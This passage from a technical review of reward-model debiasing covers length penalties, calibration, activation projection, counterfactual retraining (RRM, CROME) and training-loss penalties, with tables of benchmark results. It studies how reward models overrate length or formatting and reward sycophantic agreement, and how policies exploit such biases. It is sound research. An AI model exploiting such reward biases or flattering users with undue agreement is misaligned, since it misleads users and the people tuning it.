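which here is 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. The reward model's scores and the curve are exactly the same as before, so they can't reveal which answer is really better. That takes some outside measure of quality.

RM-Bench provides such a measure because it varies the style of correct and incorrect answers separately. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in its Hard ones it has the plainer style, and in its Normal ones the styles match. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports the accuracy of two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, with each correction:

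| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

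A model that ignored style would do about equally well in all three columns. Calibration brought GRM close to this but overcorrected FsfairX, for which the crude penalty worked better. Calibration made FsfairX 29 points worse at recognising the correct answer when that answer was the more elaborate one. This does not show up in the overall figure because the losses on Easy comparisons almost exactly cancel the gains on Hard ones.

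### Results on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues got their best results by applying the length penalty first and the calibration second. This raised the RewardBench scores of the 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, though four models' scores fell by about a point at most. The mean absolute correlation between reward score and response length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

The penalty probably contributed little. Calibration alone gained 2.93 points, and in theory adding the penalty doesn't change the result. Subtracting a straight-line penalty from the scores lowers the fitted curve by the same amount, so the penalty cancels out when the curve is subtracted. The small difference between the two versions presumably comes from implementation details.

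The gain in accuracy is good evidence that many of these models overrated length on RewardBench. It is weaker evidence that the calibration removes the right amount, because short answers are usually better on that benchmark, so any correction that favours them has an advantage. The fall in correlation is weaker still, because it mostly confirms that the subtraction worked as intended. Lamparth and colleagues point out that subtracting a feature's estimated contribution brings the measured reliance on it to zero by construction, whether or not the feature caused the higher scores.

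The method had little effect on models that had little bias. In the tests from *Debiasing Reward Models*, GRM was about equally accurate on RewardBench whether the better answer was longer or shorter, and calibration lowered its overall accuracy only from 89.0% to 88.7%. FsfairX, by contrast, was much more accurate when the better answer was longer (95.1%) than when it was shorter (77.9%). Calibration changed these figures to 93.5% and 86.0%, and raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%.

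The same method works for other features, but correcting for more of them at once isn't always better. When Huang and colleagues calibrated for markdown instead of length, the average gain was 1.86 points. Calibrating for both gained 2.58 points, less than calibrating for length alone. They suggest this may be because the two features overlap and because the method weights them equally when finding similar answers.

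They also used eight reward models to rank 184 chatbots on AlpacaEval. After calibration, the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as they did after AlpacaEval's own regression. The calibration is practical because it doesn't require knowing which chatbot wrote an answer or which instruction the answer belongs to. But it therefore fits one curve to the answers to all prompts together, and Fein and colleagues later found it less reliable for choosing among many answers to the same prompt.

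### Training a model on the calibrated scores

To test whether calibrated scores make better training data, Huang and colleagues took about 60,000 instructions with five answers each. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction formed a pair for direct preference optimisation. They did this for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with two reward models each.

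The trained models did better on AlpacaEval in all four cases when the scores were calibrated. Llama's win rate rose from about 41% to 51% with both reward models, and Gemma's from about 63% to 70%. Their answers also became 15% to 24% shorter.

These win rates are the length-adjusted ones, however. AlpacaEval's regression and the calibration both treat the effect of length as something to remove, so a model that learns to write shorter answers can gain on this metric even if it leaves out useful detail. *Debiasing Reward Models* repeated the experiment with FsfairX and a smaller version of GRM, and also reported raw win rates and scores out of ten on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o was the judge. The arrows show the change when the reward model's scores were calibrated:

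| Model trained | Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 37.8% → 43.1% | 49.7% → 47.1% | 7.64 → 7.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 37.5% → 39.8% | 47.5% → 47.6% | 7.45 → 7.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 55.3% → 60.6% | 58.6% → 51.3% | 8.07 → 7.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 58.8% → 59.9% | 57.2% → 55.6% | 8.01 → 7.87 |

The adjusted win rate rose in all four cases, but the raw win rate and the MT-Bench score each fell in three of them. These drops don't prove that the answers got worse, because the raw win rate favors longer answers and the MT-Bench differences are small. The fixed penalty beat the calibration on the adjusted win rate in all four cases, even though the calibration is the more careful method.

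Some evidence suggests that adjusting the scores has a real benefit. Ordinary preference training lowered the models' average score on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, but Huang and colleagues found that training on calibrated or penalised scores reduced this loss. Most of these tests have right and wrong answers, so they don't reward brevity in the way the adjusted win rate may.

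### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Counting characters is only one way to measure length. As a reward model reads an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the last list determines the score. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these activations that encodes the bias feature, such as length, and then remove that direction.

To find the length direction, they had a language model write a correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics questions, then rewrite it at two or three times the length. They averaged the activations for the long versions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to have length one. If this direction is *p* and the activations for a new answer are *h*, the correction is

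adjusted activations = h − α × (p·h) × p

The dot product p·h measures how far the activations point in the length direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it, which researchers call a projection. To remove several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular so that no component is subtracted twice.

In many reward models, the score is simply a weighted sum of the final activations. If *w* is the list of weights, the projection changes the score as follows:

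adjusted score = score − α × (p·h) × (p·w)

If an answer has a component of 4 in the length direction and the model gives that direction a weight of 0.3, full projection lowers the score by 1.2. If the weight is −0.3, the score rises by 1.2. Projection can therefore correct a model that overrates or underrates long answers.

The DeBERTa model was severely biased towards length. It preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. After projection, these rates were 45.8% and 46.6%, so the bias had almost gone, but the model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones on these questions. The Allen Institute model, like several newer ones, penalised verbosity, and projection raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was verbose.

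Fein and colleagues found the direction for hedging in the same way, from pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Before projection, hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, the effect was within four points of zero for all five models. Some of the remaining preference for direct answers was sensible. On MMLU, one Skywork model had preferred direct answers to hedged ones almost every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After projection, it preferred the direct version of a correct answer 65% of the time when it could identify that answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't.

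Position bias was harder to correct. The researchers moved the correct answer among four multiple-choice options and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics questions, the adjustment reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, but left it at about 7.6 points for one of the Skywork models.

### What the projection costs

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues tested the corrected models on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both when they removed only the length direction and when they removed length, position and hedging together. They report that the corrected models were statistically no worse than the originals, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The small measured loss is more convincing evidence than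 the test that the corrections did little harm. Most of that loss came from the DeBERTa model, which was already close to guessing, and the Allen Institute model, which fell from 79.8% to 77.9%.

A direction found on mathematics answers may not suit other kinds of answer. It transferred well for the DeBERTa model, whose correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the Allen Institute model, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected a rise because that model had underrated long answers in mathematics, but on RewardBench 2 its scores already increased with length before the correction. Whether the rise is an improvement depends on how much better the longer answers were, which the correlation doesn't measure.

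The strength of the projection also matters. In another experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The table gives the correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the model had identified the correct answer:

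| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Those two were already the best calibrated, so the direction probably contained real information about when they were likely to be right. Half strength didn't lower the correlation for any model. At strength 1.5, the formula reverses the component and halves its size, which destroyed nearly all the useful signal in the four newer models. The best strength differs between models, much like the coefficient of a length penalty, and finding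 it requires questions with known answers.

### Editing smaller parts of the activations

Cruder edits can do much more damage. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average difference in activations between 500 answers with markdown and the same answers in plain text, then subtracted it at several early layers of six reward models. Average accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 66–71% to 48–60%, close to guessing. The paper concludes that the average difference contained information about quality as well as formatting.

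Sun and colleagues' own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to markdown. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones, with little change overall. But the features had to suit the model. When they switched off features identified in a Skywork model in another model, Tulu, its average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

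*Debiasing Reward Models* proposes a gentler edit, which finds the neurons whose activity best tracks five features, including length and bold type, and holds them at their typical values. This avoided the large losses on Easy comparisons, but partly because it changed so little. In FsfairX it affected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and accuracy on RewardBench comparisons where the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. The training results were more encouraging, with the length-adjusted win rate rising in all four combinations of model and reward model and the raw win rate rising in three. However, several of the gains were only a point or two and could be chance.

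### Why projection failed for sycophancy

Sycophancy is undue agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues tested for it by adding a suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is 12". A good reward model should favour agreement when the user is right but not when the user is wrong. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers, then removed that direction from the activations.

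Projection reduced agreement with both wrong and correct suggestions. On a varied set of reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with a wrong suggestion on 16.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer, down from 36.5%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Across five models and four sets of questions, acceptance of correct suggestions fell in 18 of 20 cases. The Allen Institute model got worse in both respects on mathematics questions. It sided with wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and accepted correct ones 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

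The likely reason is that the models represent justified and unjustified agreement in much the same way. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' activations to tell the two apart. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models. A similar classifier separated long answers from short ones with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00. This fell to 0.51 to 0.77 after the researchers removed a single direction, so that direction held most of the information about length.

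The comparison makes length bias look easier to correct than it is. The sycophancy classifier had to separate good agreement from bad, while the length classifier only had to separate long answers from short ones. A comparable task would be to separate useful detail from padding. The mathematics experiment didn't test whether the projection could do this, because every long answer was a padded version of a short one.

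## Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Fein and colleagues found the length direction using counterfactual pairs of mathematics answers. Each pair gave the same solution in a concise and a padded version. A developer can also retrain a reward model on such pairs, hoping that its scores will then need no correction. How well this works depends on how the two versions differ and which one the training data marks as better.

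### Swapping positions

For position bias, which arises in evaluators that read two answers together, the developer can create an exact counterfactual by swapping the answers and changing the label to match. The text of both answers stays the same, so the correct verdict is as certain as before, and an answer that won when it came first should still win when it comes second.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained an evaluator of this kind and swapped the two answers in randomly chosen pairs, along with their labels. After swapping, the first answer wins about half of the comparisons, so a model gains nothing by always picking it. Including every pair in both orders would make the balance exact. Swapping helps even if the annotators favoured the first answer they read. Their mistakes stay in the data but no longer correlate with position, so the model can't learn from them to favour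 the first answer.

### Rewriting twice

Length has no exact counterfactual, because an answer can't get longer without new words. Developers usually ask a language model to rewrite an answer with more or less of the feature, but language models also make changes nobody asked for.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how misleading this can be. They added typos only to the film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked how much an opening vowel changes a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typos caused the difference.

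Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, and this version, also free of typos, scored −5.6. For an answer that originally has the feature,

effect of the feature = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

which here is zero. For an answer that originally lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the subtraction runs the other way. The original answer drops out of the comparison in both cases. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further and further from it. The method is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

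Double rewriting gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature itself. The first assumption is reasonable for typos, which GPT-4o corrects whichever way it is rewriting. It is much less reasonable for length, because lengthening an answer adds material and shortening it removes material. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that exercise is good for the heart and muscles and helps with stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A second rewrite can't cancel this difference, because the extra detail is what makes one version longer. The measured effect of length therefore includes the effect of the added content.

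When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That conclusion goes too far if the goal is agreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote their test answers twice, and reward models still chose the longer version much more often than people did, so length can count for more than it should even when its effect on the score is modest.

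### Retraining against five biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They wrote 100 pairs of answers for each. Most of the questions came from Chatbot Arena, but the sycophancy test used invented questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, and the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

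They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

The retraining had four steps:

1. Take comparisons from the reward models' original training data and label each answer for the feature, such as whether it contains a list.
2. Keep comparisons in which neither answer has the feature.
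3. Ask GPT-4o to add the feature to the answer that lost.
4. Train the reward model further on the new pairs, in which the original winner beats the altered loser.

They used 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each feature and added 250 ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons for structure and jargon, to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. They retrained four reward models this way. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

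The averages hide large differences between the features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
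| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell only because it fell for vagueness and jargon. It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Either rise could be due to chance. But even before retraining, the models chose sycophantic answers somewhat less often than people did, so training them to choose those answers even less often was likely to increase their disagreement with people.

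For length, the skew fell by 15 points but miscalibration by only 3. A model can choose padded answers at the same overall rate as people and still choose them on the wrong questions. If retraining simply makes a model less fond of a feature, without regard to which pairs people like, then roughly

change in miscalibration = change in skew × (1 − 2 × human skew)

People chose the padded answer 33.7% of the time, so the formula predicts a fall of 5.0 points for length. For jargon, human skew was 20.9%, and the formula predicts a fall of 15.0 points. For structure, human skew was about 90%, and it predicts a rise of about 8 points. The measured changes were −3.4 points for length, −17.0 for jargon and +4.7 for structure. Given the wide intervals, the results look like a general shift against each feature, with little sign that the models learned when a longer answer or a list is useful.

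Correcting several biases together worked about as well as correcting one alone. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' skew towards length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, almost exactly as much as with 1,000 length pairs alone. The retraining also lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

### Why an answer that always loses teaches dislike

The labels largely explain this shift. Suppose a reward model trains on pairs that differ only in padding, and the padded version wins a share *p* of them. The standard Bradley–Terry training loss is then lowest when

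padded score − plain score = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If the padded version wins half the time, the best difference is zero, and the model learns to be indifferent to padding. If it wins 33.7% of the time, as it did with human judges, the best difference is −0.68, and the model learns to penalize padding as much as people do. If the padded version never wins, there is no best difference, because the loss keeps falling as the difference becomes more negative. A difference of −2 still gives the padded version a 12% chance of winning, and a difference of −4 gives it a 2% chance.

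In Bharadwaj and colleagues' length data, the lengthened answer lost in every pair. The models did not learn an extreme bias against length, partly because the lengthened answer was also worse to begin with, so a model could often get the pair right on quality alone. They also made only three passes through a small set of examples. The size of the correction therefore depended on the amount of training, because the labels did not set a target such as the human rate or 50%.

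Mixing the new pairs with the original data can keep the correction from going too far, if the developer gets the proportions right. In the original data, answers with a list won 65.5% of comparisons against answers without one. For every 100 of these comparisons, adding 31 pairs in which the list loses would lower its share of wins to half. Adding 100 would lower it to a third, and the model could learn a bias against lists.

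A developer could instead add the feature to winning answers as often as to losing ones, or use tie labels. A tie counts as half a win for each answer, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Tie labels are right if the developer wants the evaluator to ignore the feature, but they would be wrong for lists if the target is human agreement, because people liked lists.

### Mixing in answers to other questions

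RRM, short for robust reward model, needs no rewriting and no list of biases. Liu and colleagues start from the idea that length, formatting and stock phrases can be recognised without reading the question, whereas a good answer has to fit the question. They therefore show the model answers that belong to other questions, and label the new comparisons by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the question, the original label stands.
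- If only one belongs, it wins.
- If neither belongs, they tie.

The method creates 14 new comparisons from each original one by borrowing answers from two other questions. If the question is about boilers, a short answer about boilers beats a long, well-formatted one about tax, and two answers about tax tie regardless of length. Most of the new comparisons are too easy to teach the model anything, so the method takes a random half and keeps only those that an ordinary reward model gets clearly wrong or is unsure about. This increased the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. The preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original comparisons. In the enlarged set, preferred and rejected answers were much closer in length.

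Liu and colleagues argue from a causal diagram that training on these data removes the influence of any feature that doesn't depend on the question. But the argument is about the labels, and a neural network trained on them may still use such features. It could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still use it when both answers are on topic, as they almost always are in practice. The training set also still contains the original comparisons, which favor longer answers.

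The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. The researchers had Gemma 2 9B answer the AlpacaEval questions and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. They also trained Gemma by direct preference optimisation on pairs that each reward model had scored:

| Use of the scores | Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
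| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Preference training | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| Preference training | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

The raw win rate rose in all three cases even though the answers became much shorter. This is better evidence than a rise in the adjusted rate alone, which was the main result for several score adjustments. Having 64 answers to choose from instead of 8 raised RRM's adjusted win rate by 15 points, compared with 4 for the ordinary model.

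Results on RewardBench were more mixed. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. According to *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), the better answer is the longer one in only 29.6% of Chat Hard comparisons, so a model can gain there simply by favoring length less. In the ordinary Chat category, where the better answer is longer 79.1% of the time, RRM lost about a point. But accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, even though a weaker preference for length should have helped, since the better answer is longer in only 6.5% of the mathematics comparisons and 35.7% of the coding ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that superficial features matter less in mathematics and coding, which might explain the lack of a gain but not the loss.

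### Adding pairs that differ in quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method that specifies the qualities that should matter instead of the biases. For each question, a language model lists qualities such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The better version is labeled as preferred in the training data.

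These pairs alone could strengthen a bias. A clearer explanation is often longer, so the model might learn from the improved answers that length is good. CROME therefore also places each pair under an unrelated question and labels it a tie. Neither version answers the new question, so the model learns not to prefer the improved one for its extra length. The researchers do the same with ordinary pairs from the original data. Like Liu and colleagues, they keep mainly the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

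They trained ordinary, RRM and CROME versions of several models on the same set of preferences, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the counterfactuals. For Gemma 2 9B, in the version that compares two answers directly, accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
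| CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

CROME's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type. Most of the advantage came from safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, it scored lower than RRM in three of the six combinations.

This pattern suggests that CROME does well partly because the reward model learns from its pairs what good content looks like. Some of that knowledge may come from Gemini. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the open model Gemma 3 27B writing the counterfactuals, CROME still beat RRM, by 85.2% to 82.5%. They take this as evidence that the method does more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge, but the evidence is weak because Gemma 3 27B is still three times the size of the model they were training.

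CROME also beat RRM in best-of-N selection. The researchers generated answers to 2,985 RewardBench prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer, and had GPT-4 compare the selections. With four answers per prompt, CROME's selection won 28% of the time, lost 14%, and tied the rest. With 32 answers, it won 45% and lost 22%. There were fewer ties with 32 answers, but CROME won about two-thirds of the untied comparisons in both cases.

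CROME's results against the ordinary reward model were almost identical to its results against RRM, at 45% to 22% with 32 answers, so RRM's choices were probably not much better than the ordinary model's in this experiment. That is hard to reconcile with RRM's large gains on AlpacaEval, but the training sets and scoring were different. RRM's biggest gains were in the length-adjusted win rate, while GPT-4's verdicts here were not adjusted for length. A judge that somewhat favors long answers would give RRM less credit for choosing short ones.

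The value of tie labels also differed between the two methods. Dropping them from RRM lowered the adjusted win rate after preference training only from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised the MT-Bench score. In CROME, every version with ties beat the one without. This is probably because RRM's other comparisons already balance length between winners and losers, while CROME's improved answers can also be longer.

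The best kind of tie depended on the test. CROME scored highest on RewardBench with ties under unrelated questions. On reWordBench, which changes the wording of RewardBench examples but not their meaning, it did best with ties in which the losing answer had been rewritten to match the winner's content. The accuracy of the standard version of CROME was about 20% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so wording still affected models trained with either method.

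### What the pairs have to get right

Retraining removes a bias and nothing else only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail: the rewrite changes only the intended feature, the label is correct, the developer has thought of the bias, and the pairs resemble the answers the model will score later.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite both versions of each answer in their test, but only the losing answer in each training pair. Any trace of GPT-4o's editing therefore appeared only in the losing answers, so the models could have learned to penalize its phrasing along with the feature. The test can't show whether this happened, because both versions carry the same traces. Rewriting the winning answers too, without adding the feature, would reduce this risk.

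RRM always labels an answer taken from another question as worse than one written for the question. Even when this rule is applied carefully, the labels can be wrong, because some answers fit many questions. For example, a polite refusal to help with one dangerous request is also a good response to another, and may be better than the on-topic answer labeled as preferred.

Targeted pairs have a serious limit, which is that developers must name the bias in advance. Training against length does nothing directly about a bias that nobody has noticed, and it can have side effects. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model that its developers had retrained on a dataset called OffsetBias, partly to reduce length bias. They found that length bias had improved less than a simple comparison suggested, and they saw signs that the model had begun to penalise complexity.

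RRM can be used without naming the bias. To test it, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data, then put it in front of some of the candidates in best-of-N selection. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although nothing in its training singled the phrase out. But the method can only work on features that are visible without the question. Sycophancy depends on what the user has just said, so an answer that flatters one user's opinion isn't flattery under a question about something else. CROME has a different gap, because it creates no pairs for a quality that the language model leaves off its list.

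The hardest condition to check is whether the pairs resemble later answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose counterfactuals can fail when they are too similar to one another, citing a 2022 study by Nitish Joshi, one of their co-authors, and He He. They argue that targeting specific features avoids this problem. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs from the same kind of instructions. A model that had learned to spot how GPT-4o pads answers would pass the test but might still overrate a person's rambling or another model's repetition.

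The best-of-N results for RRM and CROME are stronger evidence on this point. The retrained reward models chose among new answers that no one had rewritten to display a bias, and they picked better ones than ordinary reward models did. However, the results don't show which biases the retraining removed, and in both cases a language model judged the answers.

### Reward models that now penalise long answers

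Some recent reward models may have been pushed too far. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, the incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, and the correct ones averaged 171 words in the concise version and 477 in the verbose one. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution over the incorrect one, before any adjustment:

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Difference |
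|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

All four newer models penalised verbose solutions. Fein and colleagues say this is because developers curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

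The published account of the Skywork data only partly supports this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for producing accurate labels in general. People first check a small set of comparisons, using search engines and other tools. Language models then label more, using similar human-checked comparisons as examples, and the pipeline looks for new comparisons like those the current reward model gets wrong. After eight rounds, an automatic stage extends the process to tens of millions of comparisons. The paper reports that the finished models resist stylistic biases, but the pipeline selects comparisons for label quality and doesn't balance them by length. It could still have trained the models to penalize padding if the people and language models checking the labels penalized it.

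The underlying language model may also affect the penalty, which ranges from 7.5 to 13.9 points across the three Skywork models even though they share a training pipeline. Another possible cause is that the verbose solutions were worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, wrote them, and the extra length left room for clumsy or mistaken steps. Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution only once, so the concise version has none of these flaws.

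The penalty may also be specific to mathematics. On the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, the scores of all four newer models rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Part of this correlation is probably because longer answers were better, but the models don't seem to penalize length in general. Showing that curation caused the penalty would require training the same model with and without the curation, then giving both versions the same verbose solutions. Fein and colleagues compared finished models that differ in size, architecture and training data, so their results are much stronger evidence of overcorrection on these problems than of its cause.

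## Training an evaluator to ignore a feature

Counterfactual pairs are only as good as the rewriting behind them. A developer can avoid rewriting altogether by retraining the reward model on its original comparisons and adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ranking loss + λ × penalty

The ranking loss is the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty grows as the scores depend more on the bias feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. This approach requires only a measurement of the feature in each answer, with no new text. The main methods differ in how they measure the dependence.

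### Separate outputs for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length. During training, an answer's score is Q + L, and the loss has three parts:

- ranking loss = −log σ[(Q + L for the preferred answer) − (Q + L for the rejected answer)]
- length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length
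- orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

Here σ is the logistic function, and w_Q and w_L are the weights that turn the model's final activations into the two outputs. The length loss pushes whatever varies with length out of Q and into L, and the orthogonality loss makes the two outputs draw on different directions in the activations. Setting every weight in w_Q to zero could satisfy both losses, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights. After training, they discard L and use Q alone as the reward.

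They trained the model on about 22,000 human comparisons. Kendall's tau between score and length fell from 0.422 for an ordinary reward model to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the model still favoured long answers. It was right 82.4% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and 45.4% when they preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the comparisons, so these figures imply the new model chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, down from 78%.

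An evaluator can still prefer longer answers when the correlation between score and length is near zero, because the correlation is calculated across answers to different questions. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one question score 0.5 and 1.5, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another score 0 and 1. Score and length are uncorrelated across the four answers, yet the longer answer to each question scores higher. The ranking loss is unaffected by the overall level of scores for a question, so a model can reduce the penalty by lowering the scores of all answers to questions that need long answers.

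Q was still a better training signal than the ordinary score. When Chen and colleagues used it to train a small chatbot, GPT-4 rated the chatbot's answers above those from one trained with the ordinary reward model at most answer lengths. Eight students who compared chatbots with similar average answer lengths also preferred the one trained with Q.

### Matching the distributions of scores

A correlation captures only straight-line relationships. If a reward model favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones, the correlation can be zero although length clearly matters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid this by sorting answers into bins by length and comparing the whole distribution of scores in each bin with that in every other:

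penalty = sum over all pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two groups of scores differ, using the smooth function of the scores whose average differs most between the groups. With the usual choice of functions, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a stock phrase, two groups are enough.

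The idea comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Their ideal is a prediction that would stay the same if someone changed the feature and left everything else alone. Checking this directly takes counterfactual pairs, so they worked out what it implies for ordinary data. Depending on how the data arose, it implies one of two conditions:

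- Unconditional independence means that the scores have the same distribution at every value of the feature.
- Conditional independence means that they have the same distribution at every value of the feature among examples with the same true label.

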